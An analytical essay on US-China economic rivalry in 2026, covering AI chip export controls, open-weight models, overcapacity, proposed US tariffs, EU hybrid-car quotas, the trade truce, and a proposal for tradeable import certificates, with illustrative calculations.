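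Supporters of selling chips to China argue that customers who depend on American chips are less likely to build a rival industry. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). When Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching to another supplier becomes expensive, and Chinese chipmakers lose revenue they could spend on research. This argument can be sound even though Nvidia would profit from the policy.

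The events of 2026 still count against the case for selling chips to China. Washington offered the H200, and Beijing limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. James reports that domestic chips already lead the Chinese market. Advocates of selling can answer that the offer came too late, because three years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but the lesson would be hard to undo now. A Chinese official who approved large purchases would have to trust that neither this administration nor the next would block sales again.

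American officials do not agree among themselves either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed the bureau's staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau's press release attributes the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Beijing could see this as a deliberate plan to sell China just enough, but it could as easily result from an argument inside the administration.

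### The AI export program

The two arguments conflict mainly over China. Washington can withhold chips from China and still allow sales elsewhere, as long as the buyers do not pass the chips on. On November 23 it agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company may buy 100,000 of them. The other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run in Qatar, under conditions that cover remote use as well as theft.

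Like the railways Hilferding wrote about, these data centers give their owners a reason to want military protection. But the more obvious threat to the centers is Iran, not another great power.

For other buyers, the government has set up a program to export the whole AI stack. Broadly, the stack includes all the layers needed to supply AI, from minerals, energy and chips to data centers, models and applications, but the program defines it more narrowly. Each group of companies had to offer hardware, data, models, security and applications in one package (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats present these packages to foreign governments as a "menu". The packages customers choose get faster export-license reviews, help from officials in negotiations, and priority for federal financing. The financing resembles the loans that Serbia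 could get before 1914 only if it ordered its guns from the lender's country.

IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July that the program had drawn three times as many applications as officials expected, although the Commerce and State Departments were short of staff to process them. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a center that the Commerce Department is creating as the main gateway for AI exports. Since November 30, companies have been able to apply with a single deal and without a full stack, which suggests officials do not expect every customer to want everything from one seller.

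So far, the program has produced a list of sellers. Its success depends on whether it wins customers who would otherwise have chosen Chinese suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals the industry would have made anyway. Salesforce, a software company in one of the 33 groups, already supports government work in more than 30 countries and would probably have found many of its next customers without diplomatic help.

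Export controls also make American AI harder to sell. In 2026 the American company Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model within days of release, after someone bypassed its safeguards and export controls forced a shutdown for all users. Goujon and colleagues describe a backlash from businesses and middle powers, which had seen how suddenly they could lose a service they relied on. Governments that fear such a cutoff may prefer a weaker model that nobody can switch off.

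### What China has to offer and to withhold

Many models from China's leading AI companies are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot revoke access later. Goujon and colleagues think the chip shortage pushed China toward this approach, because cheap models that others run on their own machines spread Chinese technology without using Chinese computing power.

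American companies have begun to compete on the same terms. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an alternative to Chinese ones. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

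A price gap that large can outweigh the difference in quality. Suppose that Claude costs $10 a task and Ergo $1. A company with 100 tasks would pay $1,000 to use Claude and get 85 right. If it tried Ergo first and sent only the 35 failures to Claude, it would pay $100 + $350 = $450 and get at least as many right, provided it could cheaply tell which answers were wrong. The expensive American model would then be used only for the hard tasks, and Ergo, Kimi and similar models would compete for the rest. Low prices here are not evidence of overcapacity, since a smaller model costs less to run.

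Models are only one layer of the stack. Goujon and colleagues compared China with a bloc they call the G7+, made up of the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. They looked at each side's market size, share of supply and technology:

| Layer | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials, magnets and batteries | China, by far |
| Energy | China |
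| Semiconductors | G7+, by far |
| Cloud data centers | G7+, by far |
| AI models | Neither |
| Networks, such as mobile and undersea cables | G7+, slightly |
| Connected devices, such as phones and robots | China, by far |
| Applications and services | G7+, by far |

The strengths in this table lie outside the United States. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, much of the memory from South Korea, and the machines that print the finest circuits from the Netherlands. Goujon and colleagues conclude that only a coalition can match China's scale. Proposed US tariffs on Japan, South Korea and the European Union make that coalition harder to build.

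China can use its strength in raw materials against other countries by withholding exports. In April 2025 it began to require export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some carmakers outside China soon had to stop production lines. In October it announced a much broader system that covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, then suspended it under that autumn's truce with Washington. The American response includes more than 28 agreements with other countries on critical minerals, according to IANS. New mines and refineries take years to build, so for now each side can seriously harm the other.

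China is also preparing to control exports of AI itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a proposal of October 16 that covers 23 technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to serve foreign users through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would also be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The exemptions would let China keep winning users for its open models while holding back some of the knowledge behind them, much as Washington allows some exports and blocks others.

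Overcapacity enters this contest mainly through devices. Goujon and colleagues argue that China's advantages outside AI models depend on access to foreign markets, because it makes far more phones, robots and network equipment than it can use at home. They want the United States and its partners to agree on security standards that would keep Chinese equipment out of their networks, which they note could leave China with "stranded excess capacity". The security concern is serious, since a hostile government could exploit equipment inside a power grid or a port. But the policy would also close rich markets to an exporter that already has too few customers, which is dangerous according to both the surplus thesis and Copeland's theory.

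### What military advantage is worth

Economists have tried to work out how far a government should restrict trade in goods that both civilians and armies use. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, start from the fact that taxing such exports both helps and hurts the country that does it. If the United States taxes chip exports, the Chinese military pays more for chips, but American shoppers also pay more for Chinese electronics that contain them.

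In their illustration, 20 cents of each dollar of chips sold to China ends up with the Chinese military, and 10 cents returns to the United States inside electronics. In simplified form, the part of the best export tax that serves security is

t = (w × M − D) / e

where M is the share that goes to the rival's military, here 0.2, and D is the share that comes back to buyers at home, here 0.1. The weight w measures how much the government cares about winning a conflict compared with its people's consumption, and e measures how easily the rival can switch to other suppliers. With invented values for w and e, the formula gives:

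| Weight on winning, w | Ease of switching, e | Export tax for security |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 10% |

If a government can only allow a sale or forbid it, a ban becomes the better choice once the ideal tax is high enough. The 25% tariff on H200s works somewhat like the tax in the formula, though the same sales now also need a license. The last row matters for the future of the controls because, as Chinese chips improve, China can switch to them more easily, and a restriction then reduces American companies' sales with little effect on the Chinese military.

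Alekseev and Lin also estimated w from US military spending. They reasoned that a government should raise military spending until the last dollar is worth as much there as it would be to a household. If the United States were just willing to spend another $75 billion to raise its chance of winning a war with China by 0.1 percentage points, then w, the value it places on winning, would be $75 billion / 0.001, or $75 trillion. Their actual estimate is close to that, at 2.5 times annual US output.

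This estimate is inferred from current military spending, and it depends heavily on assumptions about existing stocks of weapons. It also assumes that governments set military budgets by weighing costs and benefits. If some of the money goes to deterring Russia or preserving jobs in a senator's state, Washington values beating China less than the estimate suggests. But even half the estimate would be far larger than anything at stake in the chip trade, which helps explain why the prospect of lost sales has not deterred officials from restricting exports.

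Their simulations of a US-China conflict are more useful for policy. In them, Chinese export restrictions shift the military balance more than American ones do, probably because China supplies more of the goods that armies use. China accounts for 17% of the world's exports of these goods, measured by military content, about as much as the United States and Germany together. American restrictions become much stronger than China's if all Western countries join them. Trade restrictions lose half their effect when goods can reach the rival through third countries, which is the problem the November rule addresses. Industrial policy (government support for domestic production) has five times the effect of trade policy, because countries make most of their own weapons.

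Alekseev and Lin take the probability of war as given, so their formula cannot show whether a chip ban makes war more likely. A tax that looks ideal in the model could be too high if it frightens the other side into fighting.

### Why a chip is not a barrel of oil

Chips resemble the oil that Japan lost in 1941 in that countries depend on a few suppliers and have no good substitute. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, argue that a good is strategic when it is important, when companies and armed forces will not look after it properly on their own, and when one country's gain from it is another's loss. Dependence on a few suppliers is one way a good can meet these conditions. Their examples include integrated circuits since 1980 and nitrates, an ingredient in explosives, in the First World War, when Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chile, the main source.

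The nitrate blockade failed to stop Germany from fighting on for four years, because German chemists had learned to make nitrates from air. Japan's plants for making fuel from coal, by contrast, never produced more than a little of what it needed. China's position is closer to Germany's because it makes its own AI chips. They are less efficient than Nvidia's, but China can use more of them and has the electricity to run them.

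China depends on foreign suppliers mostly for the chips that train the largest models and for some of the machines it needs to make better chips itself. It has been willing to leave H200s in Hong Kong warehouses, which suggests that it does not regard the shortage as an emergency. By contrast, Japan in 1941 probably would not have turned away American oil to encourage its own oil industry.

A cutoff also works differently, because an engine burns its fuel while a chip goes on working for years. The invented figures below compare a country that loses all its imported oil, and has two years' supply in storage, with one that loses all its imported chips. A fifth of its chips wear out each year, and it makes none at home. Its rival starts with the same number and doubles it yearly:

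| Years after the cutoff | Oil left | Chips still working | Rival's chips | Chips as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | 64 | 400 | 16% |

After two years, the country without oil cannot move its ships. The country without chips can still do nearly two-thirds of what it did before, and could do all of it if it made 20 chips a year at home, but its rival can do far more. A chip embargo therefore causes relative decline instead of setting a deadline as an oil embargo does. This is closer to the shift in power in Fearon's model than to the Japanese navy's shrinking reserves. Relative decline is usually less urgent than a deadline, but it would become urgent if Beijing came to believe that the side with more chips would soon have AI that could disarm China.

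China has good reason to expect its access to US chips to worsen, or at least to remain unreliable. In 19 months, Washington stopped sales of the H20, resumed them, allowed sales of the H200, and then restricted rented chips while Trump was preparing to meet Xi (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026). The restriction on rented chips is an interim rule that took effect without the usual public comment period (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so the next change could come just as suddenly. Under Copeland's theory, this uncertainty is itself dangerous.

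But a country that expects a cutoff can build substitutes instead of fighting. In the earlier example of his theory, a country's output was 85 if it lost trade and 95 if it went to war. If substitutes raised the 85 to 97, the country would prefer peace even if it were certain to lose the trade. China's investment in its own chips looks like a choice of this kind. The controls would be most dangerous if they also blocked substitution, by denying China chipmaking machines as well as chips, and if the effort to replace those machines failed.

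Taiwan complicates the comparison because the chips are made on an island that China claims. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia, along with most of the world's other advanced AI chips. Japan got many of the oil fields it seized in the Dutch East Indies working again, but an invader of Taiwan could not expect to do the same with TSMC's plants. They depend on skilled engineers and a steady supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software, so they would probably stop within weeks even if nobody destroyed them.

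Conquering Taiwan would therefore not solve China's chip shortage, but the export controls may weaken one of China's reasons not to attack. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that stopped its plants would have hurt China about as much as anyone. The less China receives from those plants, the less it has to lose, whereas the United States and its allies would lose the hardware their AI industry runs on. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and its claim to the island is decades older than the AI industry, so chips alone are unlikely to determine whether it attacks. By this reasoning, though, selling China some Taiwanese-made chips helps preserve peace, a benefit that neither the formula for export taxes nor Nvidia's sales figures would reflect.

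## Can governments absorb a surplus without conflict?

A trade surplus need not lead to conflict if the exporting country can use more of its own output, or if its customers can agree on how much to take. Hobson wanted to pay workers enough to buy the goods, and Kautsky thought the great powers might share out foreign markets. Both ideas have rough counterparts in 2026. Beijing has promised to raise household spending, and it has negotiated with Brussels over how many hybrid cars China may sell in Europe. Washington relies mainly on tariffs.

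### The American tariffs

On November 25, 2026, USTR found that 14 economies maintain unreasonable practices that lead to excess capacity, and it proposed a maximum tariff for each. None of these tariffs is in force yet. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that public comments close on January 5, 2027, and that hearings open on January 25. The table also lists two related duties that importers already pay:

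| American measure | Rate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Up to 20% on most goods | Proposed |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15%, including the ordinary duty | Proposed |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | Proposed |
| Vietnam | 35%, or 20% with a trade agreement | Proposed |
| India | 25%, or 17% with a trade agreement | Proposed |
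| Singapore | 20%, or 10% with a trade agreement | Proposed |
| Forced-labor tariffs on 60 trading partners | 10% or 12.5% | In force since July |
| Polysilicon and solar products | Usually 15%, plus a charge by weight or wattage | In force since December 4 |

The 20% for China overstates the increase because it includes an existing duty on Chinese goods. USTR would count China's forced-labor tariff toward the 20%. These tariffs apply to countries that Washington accuses of failing to enforce laws against forced labor, according to the broadcaster VOA (2026). In August, a news report quoted by Econbrowser said that another 7.5% would bring Donald Trump's second-term duties on China to around 20%, so those duties appear to be 12.5% now. For a $100 shipment that is also subject to the 25% duty from Trump's first term, the total duty would rise from $37.50 to $45.

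The tariffs also serve to rebuild Trump's tariff program under a different law, a purpose that has little to do with foreign factories. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that federal courts cut back the program twice in 2026. The 15% rate for the EU and Japan follows trade deals they had already made with Washington. If Japan closed a tenth of its factories, it would have no assurance of a lower rate, so the tariff gives it little reason to do so.

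Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that the tariffs will hurt efforts to reduce the world's excess capacity. FDD (2026), a Washington institute with hawkish views on China, supports part of this argument in its comments to USTR. The American trade deficit comes from low saving at home, so changes in foreign capacity have only a limited effect on it. Americans who stop buying Chinese washing machines will probably buy them from another country, perhaps with Chinese parts, and the Chinese factories will look for other customers.

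Tariffs could still reduce capacity if enough large markets raised them together. Chinese banks and local officials would then have less reason to fund plants that looked likely to lose customers. But this requires cooperation from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Washington is proposing tariffs on all three.

### Europe's quotas

As the United States buys less from China, Europe is buying more. Chinese exports to the United States fell by 23% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while exports to the EU rose by 5%, according to a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, a European think tank (Lamy, Köhler-Suzuki and do Prado, 2026). The EU's trade deficit with China was already €360 billion in 2025. Volkswagen opposed the EU's duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, but its chief executive now wants duties on plug-in hybrids.

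The 2024 duties did not cover hybrids, and Chinese carmakers began shipping more of them. On December 1, 2026, the EU limited hybrid imports from most countries for up to 200 days. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set quotas for the main suppliers a little over 15% above their 2025 sales, according to The Brussels Times' *EU imposes hybrid car import quotas, warning of 'serious injury' to industry* (2026). The Commission blamed the surge in imports on overcapacity and on trade barriers in other large markets, so those barriers became part of Europe's reason for imposing its own.

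China did well in the negotiations. *China clinches top hybrid car export quota under EU's provisional measures* (Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the EU's usual method, based on average sales from 2022 to 2024, would have allowed China only 70,000 hybrids a year. Talks raised this to 350,000, more than the 302,000 that China sold in 2025. Japan, Britain, South Korea and Turkey complained at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had settled with one country before opening its investigation.

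A Chinese trade chamber is discussing an agreement among carmakers to plan their exports and sell more expensive models. Japanese companies also moved to more expensive models under their American quota in the 1980s. European buyers may therefore pay more for their cars so that the two governments can avoid a trade war. But the quota on Chinese cars covers a small part of the problem, about 3% of the 12 million cars that Chinese dealers expect the country to export this year.

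The EU's next measure could be more abrupt. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič announced that the Commission would present a new instrument on December 9. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) describes it as an emergency brake that would let the Commission restrict imports before it finishes investigating them. The tool would formally apply to every country, but Beijing has already threatened to respond, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026).

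Europeans want a faster tool partly because China can act faster. In July the Commission opened an investigation into imports of Chinese duck meat. Such investigations usually take seven or eight months to produce even provisional duties. The next day, China temporarily banned exports of helium, which European chipmakers need. Beijing cited shortages caused by the war in Iran, and Lamy and colleagues accept that this may have been the real reason. A faster European response might deter such bans, but it would also make access to the European market less predictable, the condition Copeland considers most dangerous.

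### The truce between Washington and Beijing

In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods to more than 100%, then agreed to a truce in South Korea that autumn. Under the truce, the United States suspends certain tariffs and restrictions, and China keeps supplying American manufacturers with rare earths, according to IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on September 23, 2026, as Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit. The truce now expires on January 10, 2027, 15 days before the tariff hearings begin.

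USTR designed its proposal to fit the truce. It would keep China's rate within the agreed cap and exempt goods on the American import list that a joint US-China trade board drew up. The two governments have agreed to discuss cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

These agreements are too small to change China's surplus much. In *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent says China is keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but is behind on other farm goods. At about $400 a tonne, the soybeans are worth $10 billion, less than 1% of China's surplus with the world. The purchases matter more as a sign that each government can still get something from the other. The two sides have also discussed a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents,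 which could be useful in a crisis whatever happens to trade.

The leaders' frequent meetings give both governments a reason to postpone new measures, because neither wants to spoil the next summit. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But each extension has been short. If each two-month renewal had a 90% chance of success, the truce would have a 53% chance of surviving six renewals (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). A Chinese manufacturer deciding whether to build a plant for American customers would have to plan for both the truce's survival and its collapse.

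The truce also depends on threats. China used its control of rare earths in 2025 to make Washington lower its tariffs, and it could do so again. Washington is planning limits on the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, quoted by AsiaOne, see a possibility of "significant escalation in the near term" even if the truce is eventually extended again. Both governments learned in 2025 how much damage the other can do, which probably makes them more cautious. That caution could fade as the United States opens new mines and China builds better chips.

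### China's promise to spend more at home

Raising Chinese consumption is the most direct way to reduce the surplus, because it does not require another country to give up production. Household spending in China equals only about 40% of the country's output. If output, investment and government spending stayed the same, households would have to spend about 9% more to eliminate a current account surplus of 3.7% of output (3.7 / 40 ≈ 0.09).

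Beijing's measures have been much smaller. In 2025 it provided 300 billion yuan in subsidies for people who replaced old cars, appliances and other goods. It also began paying families 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, at a cost of about 90 billion yuan. Together these programs cost less than 0.3% of national output, and some of the subsidies went to people who would have bought the goods anyway.

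The trade-in subsidies raised sales for a time, but retail sales in December 2025 were only 0.9% higher than a year earlier. People who replace a car early because of a subsidy will not need another the following year. Beijing also halved a tax break for electric cars at the start of 2026. The early purchases and the smaller tax break may both have contributed to November's drop in car sales, so that drop probably exaggerates the weakness of overall household demand. A lasting increase in household spending would require higher wages, or better pensions and health care so that families could save less.

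Beijing has also tried to stop companies from undercutting each other. A revised competition law that took effect in October 2025 forbids online platforms from forcing sellers to charge less than cost, and carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days. In December 2026, Ryan Rong, the Shenzhen manufacturer, still described rivals bidding below cost.

Ending the price wars could even increase the trade surplus. If the government stops companies from building unneeded plants, investment falls, and the surplus grows unless output shrinks or consumption rises to make up the difference. The policy would eventually reduce overcapacity, but foreign carmakers might face more Chinese competition in the meantime.

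Local officials have good reason to resist closures. When a plant shuts, its city loses jobs and its share of the value-added tax, which China collects largely where goods are made. The benefits go mostly to factories elsewhere. Suppose ten cities each have a steel mill, and closing one would cost its city 100 million yuan a year but raise prices enough to earn each of the other nine 20 million. The country would gain 80 million, but no mayor would volunteer to close a mill. Beijing could compensate the city that closed its mill, or stop promoting officials for the output of local factories.

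Some policies that would help households would hurt exporters. Higher wages raise exporters' costs, and a stronger yuan makes imports cheaper for Chinese families but Chinese goods more expensive abroad. The employment subsidy that Fornaro and Wolf recommend would avoid those higher wage costs, but companies or their owners would have to pay for most of it. Exporters also have a strong argument in Beijing as long as their sales keep economic growth on target. AsiaOne took the leaders' December promise to keep modernizing factories as a sign that resources would keep going to industry rather than consumers.

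### A market in import certificates

If China does not spend more, its customers could limit their losses without setting tariffs country by country. Kranz (2026) proposes such a system in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, partly for a world with much more capable AI. If machines do most of the work, production could move quickly to whichever country taxes or regulates it least. Governments might then care less about the lowest price and more about keeping tax revenue, control over important decisions and meaningful work. Costs could also change faster than diplomats can renegotiate tariffs.

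The investor Warren Buffett suggested the basic idea in 2003. An exporter earns a certificate for every unit it sells abroad, and an importer must buy one for every unit it brings in. The certificate's price works like a tariff on imports and a subsidy for exports, and it changes with supply and demand.

Kranz ties the number of certificates to a production target. Suppose that country A uses 100 units of strategic goods a year and wants to make at least 90. The government auctions ten additional certificates, so imports can exceed exports by no more than ten:

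production = use − imports + exports ≥ 100 − 10 = 90

Kranz's model has two countries that each use one unit of every product. The invented figures below assume 100 products. Country A makes the first 35 more cheaply than country B, and each product further down the list costs A another dollar relative to B:

| | Free trade | Certificates | Separate tariffs and subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's production | 70 | 90 | 90 |
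| B's production | 130 | 110 | 110 |
| Products that the countries trade | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Extra cost of production worldwide | $0 | $100 | $725 |

With certificates, A makes 45 products for both countries, and B makes the other 55. A certificate costs $10, just enough to make A competitive in the last of its 45 products. Importers in A pay $550 for 55 certificates. Exporters receive $450 of this, and the government gets $100 from its auction. Taxpayers therefore do not fund the scheme, but A's buyers pay more for imports. Kranz does not estimate what the scheme would cost a real economy.

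The last column shows what happens when the two governments act separately. Each prefers a tariff, which brings in money, to an export subsidy, which costs money and mostly helps foreign buyers. Each country therefore makes half the products only for itself. Country A still reaches its target, but the world wastes about seven times as much as it would with certificates.

Certificates also protect A's production target if its partner cheats. If B secretly subsidized all its production by $5 a unit, the price of A's certificates would rise from $10 to $15 and A would still make 90 units. With a fixed tariff and export subsidy of $10, A's production would drop to 80 units. This is an advantage over ordinary trade agreements because hidden subsidies are hard to prove.

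But partners could retaliate in other ways, by taxing A's exports or refusing to buy them, which would make A poorer even though it would still meet its target. They would probably also win a case at the WTO. In 2002 a WTO panel ruled against India for making carmakers balance imports with exports, and the money exporters earn from certificates could count as a prohibited subsidy. Kranz suggests the government could sell unlimited certificates at a maximum price, which would make the import rule look more like a tariff. Once the price reached that maximum, though, production could fall below the target.

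Countries could not easily test the system on a small scale. If it covered only rare earths, a large domestic producer could restrict output, drive up the price of certificates and so keep out foreign competitors. Kranz therefore recommends including many industries from the start. Governments would have to accept a large change in trade law before they had much evidence that the system worked.

The proposal also leaves B's problem unsolved. B's production falls from 130 to 110, and if its households cannot buy more, it has idle factories and unemployed workers. In Kranz's example, B asks only to make the 100 it uses, so both countries' targets fit within the world's total use of 200. If B insisted on making 120 and A on making 90, the total would be 210, and no certificate price could satisfy both. Kranz assumes that openly demanding a surplus would do too much diplomatic damage. That might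 restrain what Beijing announces, but Beijing would still want to keep the factories running.

### Third countries and rival blocs

Most of the growth in Chinese exports in 2026 probably went to countries outside the United States and Europe. China's total exports grew by 18% in yuan over eleven months, much faster than its sales to the EU did in the first half of the year. Chips and computers for the AI boom account for part of the growth, and their buyers want them. Cars and steel are more likely to displace local products.

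The pressure on these countries can grow quickly. Suppose an exporter sells 40 cars to the United States, 30 to Europe and 30 to everyone else. The United States then cuts its purchases to 30, and Europe caps its own at 34.5, 15% above the old level. If the exporter's total sales grow by 10% to 110, everyone else has to take 45.5 cars, an increase of more than half.

Middle-income countries have also put up barriers. Turkey put an additional 40% tariff on Chinese cars in 2024, Brazil has raised its tariff on electric cars in steps to 35%, and Mexico introduced tariffs of up to 50% in January 2026 on cars and other goods from countries it has no trade agreement with. Turkey and Brazil have also encouraged Chinese carmakers to build factories there. Such factories can ease a trade dispute, as Japanese plants in Ohio did. But VOA reports that the US government lists policies that expand capacity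 in third countries among the Chinese practices it considers unreasonable, so factories that satisfy Brazil could prompt a new US complaint.

Some American experts want a common front instead. At USTR's hearing, Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, proposed a new agreement under which the United States would charge low or no tariffs on critical goods from countries that adopt common standards and tariffs on China. A large enough group could do what separate tariffs cannot, because Chinese factories would have few other rich customers. The group would also confirm Beijing's fear that its rivals mean to shut it out, unless members offered to lower their tariffs as Chinese consumption rose.

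Import certificates could create blocs too. In Kranz's general version, each country rates how reliable its suppliers are. The certificates that an importer earns or owes for each unit are

certificates per unit = w × (reliability − target share)

where w is the product's importance. If w is 1 and the target share is 0.6, an importer earns 0.2 certificates for a unit from an ally rated 0.8 but owes 0.5 for one from a rival rated 0.1. A government that distrusted China could set its rating so low that little trade survived.

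Kranz's model of coercion suggests that a country can protect itself without ending trade with a rival. In the model, a country threatened with a trade cutoff concedes half the difference between its own loss and its rival's. If the United States would lose 10 from a cutoff and China would lose 6, China could obtain a concession worth 2. The United States can avoid this by reducing its own loss to 6 while continuing to trade. Buying from a rival even adds to a country's security if the rival would suffer badly from losing the sale. By this measure, Europe is safer buying from a Chinese carmaker that depends on European buyers than from a Chinese refinery whose rare earths Europe cannot replace. Europe's hybrid quota lets the carmaker keep selling there, while a general tariff on Chinese goods would treat the two suppliers alike.
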